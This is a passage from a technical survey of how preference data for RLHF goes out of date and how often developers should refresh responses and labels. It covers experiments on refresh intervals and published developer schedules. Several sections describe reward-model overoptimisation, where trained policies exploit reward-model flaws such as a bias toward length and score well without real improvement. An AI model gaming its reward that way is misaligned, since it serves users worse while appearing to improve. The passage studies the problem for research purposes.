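Policy shift means the policy now writes replies unlike the labelled ones. After a year of training, the assistant might answer with an hour-by-hour rehearsal plan. The old label is still correct, but it gives little guidance about such plans. Task shift means the prompts, the product or the annotation rules have changed. The developer might have moved the assistant into a voice product, where long replies are tiresome, or told labellers to put practical help first. Preference drift means people now choose differently between the same two replies to the same prompt.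 Users might have tired of sympathy and now prefer the blunt reply.

| What has changed | Remedy | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's replies | Label replies from the current policy | Label new replies to old prompts, under the old rules |
| Prompts, product or annotation rules | Collect current prompts and label the replies under current rules | Label one policy's replies to old and new prompts, or the same pairs under old and new rules |
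| People's preferences | Replace the old labels or give them less weight | Relabel old pairs under the old rules |

### Telling the causes apart

These changes often happen together, so when a reward model's accuracy drops on new data, the drop alone does not show which of them caused it. Each test varies one of them and keeps the others fixed.

Relabelling old pairs can detect preference drift because the replies and the task stay the same. But labels also change because people are inconsistent. In the small retest described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, so about a third of the labels could change without any drift.

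When people judge old pairs again, the direction of the changes in their choices is more informative than the number of changes. Suppose they judge 500 pairs and 160 choices change. If the changes are random, about 80 should switch from the longer reply to the shorter one and 80 the other way. If 110 switch to the shorter reply and 50 to the longer one, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the share of choices favouring shorter replies has risen by 12 percentage points. The developer should use the same annotators or recruit new ones in the same way, because a different population could produce the same imbalance.

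To test for policy shift, the developer has the current policy answer old prompts and asks people to judge pairs of its replies. The developer then compares the old reward model's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on relabelled old pairs that it did not train on. Since both sets have fresh labels, preference drift should affect both. Lower accuracy on the new pairs suggests policy shift, unless the replies in them are closer in quality and so harder for anyone to rank. Measuring how often two annotators agree on each set would help to rule that out.

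If the rules have changed, the developer can randomly give half of today's annotators the old instructions and the other half the new ones. If the prompts have changed, the developer can have one fixed policy answer both old and new prompts.

What the developer should pay for depends on why the data is out of date. Relabelling old pairs after a policy shift would mostly confirm labels that were already right. A response refresh would not help after preference drift, because it relies on the old reward model.

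### How training moves a policy away from its labels

Training itself partly causes policy shift. It makes high-scoring replies more common, including some that score well only because the reward model has overgeneralised. As the policy changes, more of its replies are of kinds with few labels in the reward model's training data, which leads to overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of policy shift with GPT-3 models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated annotator to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each one by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. The simulated annotator's preferences and the task stayed fixed, so policy shift was the only kind of staleness in the experiment.

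As optimisation continued, the simulated annotator's score first rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The gain in the simulated annotator's score followed these curves:

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and disappears entirely at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it still held when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

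Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more labels also improved the results. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty did not improve the true score at any given distance. It acted like early stopping, although Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors in the reward model's scores cannot fully explain the decline. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, both follow bell curves, and the error's variance is a quarter of the quality's. Selecting replies that score one point higher then raises true quality by 0.8 points on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the decline mainly to replies outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers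 were always better in the labelled pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They expect repeated rounds of fresh labels to reduce this problem, but not the loss from random errors.

DPO can overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods well. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation.

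V12, a version of Meta's social chatbot model released in November 2024, appears to have been overoptimised. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred V12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time. But in a test with real users, V12 barely changed how many people engaged and lowered engagement per active user by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable, and recommend keeping such win rates below 65%.

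Their results do not support a fixed limit of 65%. V14 has a win rate of 68.1% in their appendix, although they write that later versions stayed within the limit, and it raised engagement per active user by 11.2%. Disagreement between sets of prompts may be a better warning sign. On internal traffic, V12's win rate under the reward model was only 43.7%, compared with 57.3% for V14.

### Whether comparing two replies helps

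Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a scalar reward model, which gives each reply its own score, has another weakness when the policy changes, because its scores depend on the mixture of replies in the training data. They propose a preference model that reads two replies together and predicts the share of people who would choose each. They then train a policy whose replies, according to this model, people would on average prefer to those of any other policy. In game theory, such a policy is a Nash equilibrium.

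Three replies to the panicking speaker illustrate the problem with scores: the blunt one, the same blunt reply with a useful tip added, and the warm one. Almost everyone (95%) prefers the blunt reply with the tip to the one without it. The choice between blunt and warm is a matter of taste, and 60% prefer the warm reply to either blunt one.

No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these preferences. The warm reply would have to score 0.41 above each blunt reply, so the two blunt replies would have equal scores, but the 95% preference between them requires a gap of 2.94. The reward model can only approximate the preferences, and its scores depend on which pairs are most common.

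Suppose the policy writes the plain blunt reply 80% of the time, and the warm reply and the blunt reply with the tip 10% each. Even with unlimited labels on pairs drawn from this policy, the best-fitting scores imply that only 18% of people prefer the warm reply to the blunt one with the tip, when the true figure is 60%. If the policy later writes the plain reply only 2% of the time and the other two 49% each, scores fitted to its new pairs imply 59%. People's preferences haven't changed, but the earlier reward model would steer the policy towards the wrong reply.

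A model that compares two replies can learn the 95% and both 60% figures separately, whichever pairs are most common. Munos and colleagues prove this assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any pattern of preferences. They therefore expect that developers can keep such a model and extend it with new labels, whereas developers would have to retrain a scalar model completely as the policy changes.

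They acknowledge that, with limited data, a preference model's accuracy still depends on how many labels it has for similar replies. If nobody has judged a rehearsal plan, a model that compares pairs of replies has no labels from which to learn what people think of one. Its advantage over a scalar model also disappears in the ideal case if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because the scalar model then learns the right scores from any mixture that covers all the replies. Their summarisation experiments compare ways of training a policy and do not test how either kind of model becomes out of date.

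The V12 results suggest that pairwise models may have only a small practical advantage over pointwise ones. Nie and colleagues used only pointwise scores to guide reinforcement learning, but they also checked V12 with a pairwise model. That model rated V12 above its predecessor 66.8% of the time, so it also failed to detect the problem.

### Meta's reward models, batch by batch

Nie and colleagues also tested reward models from four dates on four batches of preference data. Each model had trained on all the batches up to its date. The table gives the models' accuracy on static chat data, in which annotators judged replies to recorded conversations.

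| Reward model | 23 September 2024 batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model did 15 points worse on a batch from less than four weeks later. Its labels seemed at first to have become outdated within a month.

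If so, new kinds of prompts and replies are a more likely reason than people reversing their preferences, because a model can learn about them without unlearning anything. If a quarter of preferences had reversed and the December model had learned the new ones, it would get most of the affected September pairs wrong, and its accuracy on that batch would fall to about 61%. It scored 74.2%, slightly better than the September model. Preference drift should also lower accuracy further as the gap in time grows, but the September model did equally well on batches from one month and three months later.

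The argument is weaker if the model could identify the period a conversation came from, because it could then learn each period's preferences separately and score well on both old and new conversations.

The reward models had to adapt to several changes. Meta began letting users request images from the chatbots on 11 September and began letting the chatbots create images without being asked on 30 September, between the first two batches. It also released new versions of the policy on 30 September, 25 October and 25 November. The annotation questions changed as new features and failures appeared, although Nie and colleagues say they adjusted the guidelines as little as possible. Later reward models also had more training data, which could explain why the November model did better than its predecessors on the December batch.

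A more basic uncertainty is whether the reward models were tested on pairs from their own batches that they had already been trained on. Nie and colleagues mention an evaluation set but do not state that they kept its pairs out of reward-model training. They do state that they kept out the conversations used to compare policies, but that is a separate test.

Their experiment on annotator agreement gives a reason for doubt. Trained pointwise models scored about 60% on test pairs with one randomly chosen label and 71% on unanimous pairs. In the comparison across batches, scores were similar to that 60% on unseen batches and to the 71% on the models' own batches. The batches may consist mostly of clear-cut pairs, but the models may also have memorised some of the labels. If they did, much of the 15-point drop could be ordinary overfitting, and the December model's 74.2% would not show that old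 and new preferences agree. Testing the September model on September pairs it had never seen would settle the question.

Meta has better evidence about outdated prompts. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model twice with reinforcement learning, once on prompts from conversations with the chatbot's latest version and once on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Engagement per active user was 10.6% higher with the newer prompts. The prompts include the chatbot's earlier turns as well as users' messages, so the result mixes task shift with policy shift, and it could occur without any change in what people prefer.

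### Evidence that preferences themselves change

Much of the research on preference drift uses simulated drift. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) proposed a version of DPO that gives older labels less weight in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. To test it, they created drift by switching from one reward model to another partway through a dataset, suddenly or gradually, or by changing which group's opinions supplied the labels. Such experiments measure how well a method works under a known change, but they don't estimate how often or how fast real preferences change.

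In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues showed participants pairs of hypothetical patients and asked who should receive the only available kidney. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in varying order so that people would not recognise them. Participants departed from their own usual choice 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often on difficult pairs.

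These figures do not measure drift, because they combine changes of mind within a session with changes between sessions. Ordinary inconsistency could produce them.

The better evidence for change comes from models that Keswani and colleagues fitted to each person's choices. Models fitted to different sessions disagreed slightly more as the time between the sessions grew. For the 153 least consistent people, a model trained on one session also made more errors the further ahead it had to predict, and this trend was clear for three of the four training sessions. Constant random error would make predictions less accurate, but the errors would not increase with time.

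Fatigue could also cause this, if people answered more carelessly in later sessions. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that this might reflect tiredness or a preference becoming clearer, and that researchers cannot tell which from the choices alone. The study also lasted days rather than months and did not involve replies from a language model.

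In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how people's ratings of chatbot answers change. Their browser extension asked people to rate a conversation when it ended and again after a related event. For example, someone who had asked for travel advice might rate it again after receiving a booking confirmation. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and gave 71 follow-up ratings. When they changed their trust ratings, they mostly lowered them, often because they had checked the answer against other sources.

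The evidence is thin, since the study had only eight participants and trust, one of six qualities they rated, showed a barely significant change (p = 0.045). It also concerns people learning more about one answer, which can happen without their values changing. Asking new annotators to judge the same answer would probably reproduce the first impression. The remedy is to ask people later, once they know how the advice turned out.

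Opinion surveys give indirect evidence of change over longer periods. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that language models match people's answers in the latest wave of a survey better than those in earlier waves. The paper suggests this is partly because human feedback comes from present-day annotators and partly because there is more recent text online than older text. Public opinion evidently changed enough between waves to affect the match, but opinions on social questions may change at a different rate from preferences between chatbot replies.

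None of these studies measures whether annotators expect more as models improve. Higher expectations would not necessarily make comparisons out of date, because annotators who became stricter about both replies by the same amount would rate each one lower but still prefer the same one.

Better models can also make preferences appear to drift. Suppose that in most old pairs one reply contained a factual mistake, so annotators usually chose the accurate one. If both replies in most new pairs are accurate, annotators will choose by tone or length more often, and the newer labels will seem to show that people care less about accuracy. Relabelling the old pairs would show whether annotators still reject the mistakes.

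## Experiments on how often to refresh

Relabelling old pairs can show that preference data are out of date, but not how soon a developer should have replaced them. Researchers study this by training the same model several times with different intervals between refreshes. They can vary how often they refresh the responses, which a developer can do after every training step, or the labels, which may take people weeks. Results for one may not hold for the other.

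### New responses with the same judge

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they refreshed the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses generated by a copy of the model, and replaced that copy with the current version every s updates. With s = 1, the responses always came from the latest version. In offline training they never replaced the copy, so every response came from the starting model.

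The training data covered two tasks. For mathematics problems, a program checked the final answers, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. For instruction following, an existing reward model scored several responses to a real user's prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. Lanchantin and colleagues collected no new human labels. All the instruction-following runs used the same reward model, so the human judgements behind it were equally old at every value of s.

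This table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge.

| Updates between response refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| No refresh (offline DPO) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 58.9% | – |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| 5 | – | 78.7% |
| 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |

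On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. Each update used 64 problems, so the copy could answer 6,400 problems before it needed replacing. The scores for the three intervals differ by less than two points, with standard errors of just over one point. Those errors come from sampling each trained model's answers 50 times, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary if training were repeated.

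On instruction following, refreshing the data after every update (s = 1) beat offline training by 30 points, and refreshing every 10 updates beat it by 28. The model with s = 5 scored below the models with the next shorter and next longer intervals, which suggests that differences of about three points are weak evidence of the interval's effect.

The instruction-following results include no setting between s = 10 and no refresh at all. Training lasted 1,500 updates, so s = 10 allowed up to 150 refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried s = 100, which would have allowed about 15, but dropped it because it was too unstable with their settings. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the 28-point gain a developer could expect from generating new responses only three or four times in a run.

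Some of the five-point gain in mathematics could also come from updating the reference model, from which DPO measures its margin. Lanchantin and colleagues updated it in the runs with refreshed responses but kept it fixed at the starting model in the offline run. They kept it fixed throughout the instruction-following runs, so updating it can't explain the much larger gain there.

Fresh responses also gave the policy more chances to exploit the reward model's bias toward long answers. Responses grew longer during the online and frequently refreshed instruction-following runs, and Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which version of each model to keep. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length. Online training on instruction following alone more clearly harmed other abilities, lowering Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

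### Why some training methods need fresher responses

Many developers allow far less delay than 100 updates. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reports stable training when the generating model received new parameters every one to four updates. For the language model *Motif 3* (2026), developers discarded any response more than one update old.

The training method accounts for part of the difference. These systems used reinforcement-learning losses that assume the current policy generated the responses. DPO doesn't assume this, because it can compute a margin for any pair of responses. Developers can partly correct a reinforcement-learning loss by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. If training has raised that probability from 10% to 20%, the token gets a weight of 2. But these ratios become extreme as the two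 policies diverge, so *Motif 3* capped them as well as limiting the age of the responses.

Lag can also arise when a developer intends to refresh after every update. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two sources of lag. If the generating model gets new parameters only every few updates, its lag grows steadily and then drops at each replacement. If it gets them after every update, it still lags, often by a roughly constant amount, because copying parameters, writing responses and waiting in a queue take time. Shortening the refresh interval removes the first kind of lag but not the second.

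In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) changed the loss to make older responses more useful. They regularly replaced the reference model with a recent version of the policy and limited the influence of tokens whose probability had changed a lot. On mathematics, their version of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, could refresh its responses up to 64 times less often without losing accuracy.

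They obtained a similar result on instruction following with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Online training won 1.3 to 1.6 times as many comparisons as offline training with the ordinary losses, but offline training matched it with the modified losses. For this to work, the offline responses had to be fairly probable under the starting model, which a developer can check before training. The result is evidence against a fixed rule for how often to generate responses, but like Lanchantin's experiment, it doesn't show how soon human labels need replacing.

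### Spending a fixed label budget in stages

New responses help a lot even with an old reward model, but in the tests in *D2PO* (2024) they could not replace new labels. *D2PO* compared methods that used the same number of labels. One method collected all its labels at the start to train a fixed reward model, which then judged new responses throughout training. The others collected labels gradually, on responses from the changing policy, and did much better.

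*D2PO* used each batch of new labels to update a reward model, which then scored many more responses from the current policy. In three of the settings, this produced higher quality with the same number of labels, or reached a given quality with fewer. So a small number of fresh labels can keep a reward model accurate enough to score many more fresh responses.

In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of how often labels are collected. They trained Gemma-2b, a small 2024 model, on about 10,000 labels per task and varied the number of collection phases. They used a reward model in place of human annotators, and used the same reward model to judge the final responses against reference texts written by people.

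| Training | Label collection | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | All at the start | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| BPO | Two phases | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| DPO | At every update | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| BPO | At every update | 89.5% | 93.5% |

Unlike DPO, BPO updates the reference model each time it collects labels, replacing it with the policy that wrote the new responses. With only one phase, the two methods are the same. Adding a second phase raised the win rate by eight points on summaries and seven on dialogue, but it changed the reference model halfway through training as well as adding new labels.

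The last two rows help separate these effects. On summaries, collecting labels at every update raised DPO's win rate by 5 points, and moving the reference model added another 12. On dialogue, fresh labels added 8 points and moving the reference model added 3. Part of the apparent benefit of frequent labelling may therefore come from letting the policy move further from where it started.

For BPO, the second phase accounted for nearly half of the total improvement on summaries and about 60% on dialogue. Two phases are much easier to arrange than 625, the number of updates in the summarisation run. But the repeated offline runs on dialogue varied by more than four points around their average, so the seven-point gain is uncertain. Preferences also could not drift, because the simulated annotator never changed.

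### DeepMind's test of online labelling

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment from Google DeepMind. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices between responses to as many as 200,000 prompts, one choice per prompt, in batches of 64. All the choices came from a simulated annotator, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It drew each choice at random, with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model.

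They compared four ways of collecting the choices.

| Method | Policy that wrote the labelled responses | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy throughout | Two random responses |
| Periodic | A new policy every 400 batches (25,600 choices) | Two random responses |
| Online | A new policy every batch (64 choices) | Two random responses out of sixteen |
| Information-directed exploration | A new policy every batch (64 choices) | The most disputed pair out of sixteen responses |

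Information-directed exploration collects labels for the comparisons where the reward model's predictions are most uncertain. Alongside its main output, the reward model has an ensemble of 100 small networks, each of which estimates the probability that one response would beat the other. The method computes the variance of these estimates for every pair among the sixteen responses, then sends the annotator the pair with the highest variance.

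This rule avoids many comparisons that would produce arbitrary labels. If every network gives a probability of 50%, the responses are predicted to be equally good and the variance is zero. If half the networks give 10% and half give 90%, the average is also 50% but the variance is high, and a label can help show which networks are right. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The networks' predictions differed least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral".

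Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 preference labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000, a measured reduction of more than tenfold. The simulated annotator judged the win rates on prompts kept out of training.

Frequent labelling alone cannot explain the tenfold saving. Online training and information-directed exploration both update after every 64 choices, so the difference in their results comes mainly from which pairs they label. The online method differs from the offline one in several ways besides frequency. It samples sixteen responses per prompt and trains the policy on the two that the reward model scores highest and lowest, while the offline method trains on random pairs. It also adjusts the existing reward model and policy after each batch instead of training each once, and it changes the policy's training signal.

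Without that last change, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, performance in online training improved for a while and then fell sharply. Their method normally changes the probability of a response by an amount that depends on p − ½, where p is the estimated chance that it beats the other response. The nudge adds a small positive constant to that signal. For example, if p is 0.7 for one response and 0.3 for the other, the signals are 0.2 and −0.2. A nudge of 0.05 makes them 0.25 and −0.15, so training pushes the first response's probability up more strongly than it pushes the second's down. Lowering the learning rate also delayed the fall, but it reduced performance.

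The comparison at 20,000 labels also does not test an intermediate interval. The periodic method first updates its policy after 25,600 choices, so at 20,000 it is still collecting labels on responses from the starting model. Asghari and colleagues write that periodic training improves as the interval shrinks, but they ran only one interval, 400 batches. The best interval could be between 64 and 25,600 choices, or outside that range.

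### The projected thousandfold gain

The paper's most striking number is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of offline training and another to those of information-directed exploration, both of the form

win rate = 1 − ½ × (n / a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. If the curves continue to hold, a million labels with exploration would do as well as a billion offline, a thousandfold saving. Their largest offline run had 200,000 labels, so the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many as they tested.

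The projection is sensitive to b, which determines how fast each curve approaches a win rate of 100%. As a rough illustration, suppose the saving is exactly tenfold at 20,000 labels. For it to reach a thousandfold at a million labels, b must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.9, the saving there would be about 340-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising toward 100%, but a policy with 9 billion parameters might level off below that.

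Even the measured saving could be harder to achieve with human annotators. At 64 choices per batch, collecting 20,000 choices takes more than 300 rounds of generating responses, gathering judgements and updating the models. A simulated annotator answers at once, but training would have to pause for human judgements unless the developer let it continue with labels on slightly older responses. The most disputed pairs may also be harder for people to judge, which would raise the noise rate.

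No published experiment appears to have varied the labelling interval with human annotators while keeping the total number of labels fixed. Such a test could randomly assign 30,000 human judgements to training runs that collect them in one, three or twelve phases. It would need the same annotators, instructions and reference-model rule in every run, and new human comparisons to judge the results. Each run would also need to be repeated, given how much the offline results varied in *BPO*.

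### Four rounds of new labels

Repeated labelling is supposed to prevent overoptimisation by covering the kinds of responses the policy has learned to produce. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the simulated annotator. In each round, the previous round's policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the simulated annotator labelled them. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 reinforcement-learning steps.

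After the first round, the policy's true score, from the simulated annotator, fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at high divergence in the comparisons that restarted from the base policy. The gap between the reward model's scores and the true scores was smaller by then, but it remained.

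Fresh labels helped even when the number of labels stayed the same. In one version, Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model only on the latest 1,000 pairs and restarted the policy from the same base model every time. The fourth round still did much better than the first. The later labels compared responses from an already optimised policy, so the new reward model could recognise some of the flaws the first policy had exploited.

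Keeping the pairs from all previous rounds worked best. By the fourth round, this gave the reward model 4,000 pairs, compared with 1,000 when it used only the latest batch. When Wolf and colleagues mixed all the batches but kept the total at 1,000, the result was only slightly better than using the latest batch alone. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from having more labels.

They also tried reusing past reward models instead of past labels. Averaging the scores or the parameters of all past reward models gave about the same result as using only the newest one. With the larger reward models, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as keeping all the labels.

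Results also depended on which parameters the policy started each round with. Restarting from the base policy was the most reliable, because it discarded any bad behaviour learned in the previous round. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst. Once such a policy had overoptimised in the second round, it did not recover even with a better reward model, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of the earlier and later parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

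This result matters for any schedule in which training continues while new labels arrive. If the policy overoptimises before the next batch arrives, the new labels may not repair it. A developer who continues from the latest policy needs to stop training before that happens, or keep earlier versions to return to.

### What "three rounds" means

Wolf and colleagues found that most methods improved little after the third round. They used 1,000 labels and 6,000 training steps in every round, so the experiment cannot show whether six rounds of 500 labels would have beaten three rounds of 1,000.

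Some flattening would occur even if all labels were equally useful, because when the developer keeps old labels, the second round doubles the dataset but the fourth enlarges it by only a third. The small reward models may also have reached the limit of what they could learn. A larger reward model might need fewer rounds because it overoptimises less, or it might benefit from more because it can keep learning from new labels.

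The simulated annotator and the type of instruction also stayed the same throughout. In a product, a fourth round might include the first labels on a new feature or the first evidence that preferences have drifted. The plausible lesson for large models is that repeated labelling has diminishing returns while the task, annotators and training procedure stay fixed, but the results don't support three as the right number of rounds for those models.

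A theoretical result by Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, also suggests that developers may not need ever more rounds. Ye and colleagues assume that updating a language model is expensive and ask how a developer could learn from a few large batches. Their guarantee has two parts:

number of rounds: the smallest T that is at least 2d

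labels per round: 18T × log(2T × M / δ) / ε²

Here d measures how often a model that fits all earlier comparisons can still mispredict new ones, M is the number of preference models considered, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best one. Halving ε requires about four times as many labels in each round, but the number of rounds depends mainly on the problem's complexity.

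The proof relies on choosing informative comparisons. In each round, the method compares its current best policy with the policy that has the greatest remaining uncertainty. The total uncertainty over all rounds, suitably measured, is at most d, so the average over 2d rounds is at most one half. Therefore, in at least one round, the uncertainty was low enough for that round's policy to meet the target.

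Nobody knows d for a large language model, so developers cannot calculate a number from the theorem. In their experiment, Ye and colleagues also replaced the search for the most uncertain policy with a simpler method, picking the best of four responses. After three rounds with a simulated annotator, their 7-billion-parameter model won 17.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 9.4% for offline training. The extra responses probably account for some of that gain. Their method trained on all past labels and restarted from the initial policy each round, as did Wolf and colleagues' most reliable version.

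### Whether more frequent is always better

The case for refreshing as often as possible has four premises.

1. Labels are most useful when they cover the kinds of responses that the current policy writes.
2. Every training update changes the policy, so the labelled responses start to become outdated at once.
3. A shorter interval therefore makes each label more useful.
4. The extra usefulness is worth the cost of refreshing more often.

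The first premise is well supported. Offline training can only learn from what its dataset covers, so *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) treats active collection of new data as necessary for learning efficiently. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, 1,000 labels on newer responses were more useful than 1,000 on older ones.

The second premise is true, but the change may be too small to matter. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit on mathematics from refreshing more than once every 100 updates. On instruction following, training was unstable at the same interval. They had set the penalty constant β ten times lower for that task, which may have let the policy move further between refreshes. The number of updates is thus a poor measure of how outdated a response is, because the same 100 updates could barely change one policy but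 move another well outside its training data.

Loss of diversity weakens the third premise. In the mathematics runs with refreshed responses, the policy's next-token predictions became much more certain as training went on (entropy collapse). Such a policy tends to write similar responses to the same prompt, and comparing them gives little information. If all the responses to a mathematics problem are right, or all are wrong, no pair can be formed. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on both tasks together, about half the problems in each batch produced no pair. With a very short refresh interval, all the new pairs come from the less varied policy, though the interval does not necessarily cause the collapse. Older responses, or a method that looks for disputed pairs, can supply the contrast.

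Defenders of frequent refresh can reasonably argue that developers should combine it with better ways of choosing pairs, as Asghari and colleagues did. But the benefit then depends on asking about the right responses, not just on refreshing often. An annotator who labels near-duplicates every hour may teach the model less than one who labels well-chosen pairs every month.

The objection to the fourth premise is the amount of computation required, which depends on how the developer retrains. Suppose a developer collects 200,000 labels in eight equal rounds and, after each round, trains a new reward model on all the labels collected so far. The reward models then process 900,000 labels in total, 4.5 times as many as if the developer had trained once. With a round for every 64 labels, the total would be about 1,560 times as many as training once. Incremental updates avoid this extra computation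 but remove the protection of restarting from the base policy. Asghari and colleagues needed the affirmative nudge to keep their incremental training stable, and Wolf and colleagues could not recover policies that had already overoptimised.

Refreshing responses mainly requires computation, and doing it every 10 or 100 updates lets the developer generate all the responses for that period in parallel. Each additional round of label refresh also requires preparing new pairs and waiting for people to judge them. Small batches make label quality harder to monitor. If 20% of labels are wrong, an error rate measured on a batch of 64 would typically be off by five percentage points, enough to hide a moderate change in the annotators' reliability.

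## How often developers have collected new preferences

Developers have had to choose how often to collect human labels without an experiment that compares intervals, but some have published what they did. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant. *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cover Meta's general-purpose models, and Nie and colleagues describe CharacterFlywheel, the process behind Meta's social chatbots.

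| Model | New human labels | New versions of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Throughout a final phase of about five weeks | Roughly weekly in that phase |
| Llama 2-Chat (2023) | Weekly | Five RLHF versions |
| Llama 3 (2024) | In every round | Six rounds |
| CharacterFlywheel (2024–2025) | 25 to 41 days between the four batches with published dates | 15 versions in about 15 months |

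These schedules show what developers found practical. Judging whether the new labels helped requires knowing what else changed at the same time.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai and colleagues first collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses from a model that had not been through RLHF. They then collected 52,000 comparisons of better responses, which a reward model had usually picked as the best of 16. In the last five weeks, they added 22,000 comparisons of responses from RLHF policies, or about 4,400 a week.

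Bai and colleagues updated the policies because their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had few labelled responses. A policy trained to score well produces more of these high-scoring responses, which annotators can then label. In each cycle, the team mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they showed annotators responses from several versions of the policy at once.

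Annotators clearly preferred the resulting models to an RLHF model trained without the last 22,000 comparisons. But the newer models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, including a reward model that could process twice as much text. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with equal amounts of data and identical settings, one using the 44,000 early comparisons and the other using about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Annotators preferred the policy trained with data from all three stages.

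The controlled comparison rules out the amount of data and the settings as explanations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly schedule. A third of the second policy's data came from the best-of-16 stage, and a single large batch of labels on a well-trained policy might have worked as well as five small ones. The annotators also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think their quality probably improved, so the later labels may have been both more accurate and more relevant.

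### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. According to *Llama 2*, a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy's responses change, so the developers gathered new comparisons with the latest versions of the model before each new round of tuning. Annotators wrote their own prompts, so each batch contained new prompts as well as new responses.

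The reward models also kept improving as the data grew, with no sign of levelling off. Each weekly batch made the dataset both larger and more up to date, and the published results don't separate the effects of these two changes.

Llama 3's developers collected new preference labels and example answers in each of six rounds. They trained the reward model on all the preference labels collected so far, but trained the policy with DPO mainly on the latest batches, whose responses were closer to what the current policy would write. As the model improved, they made the prompts more complex to target its remaining weaknesses.

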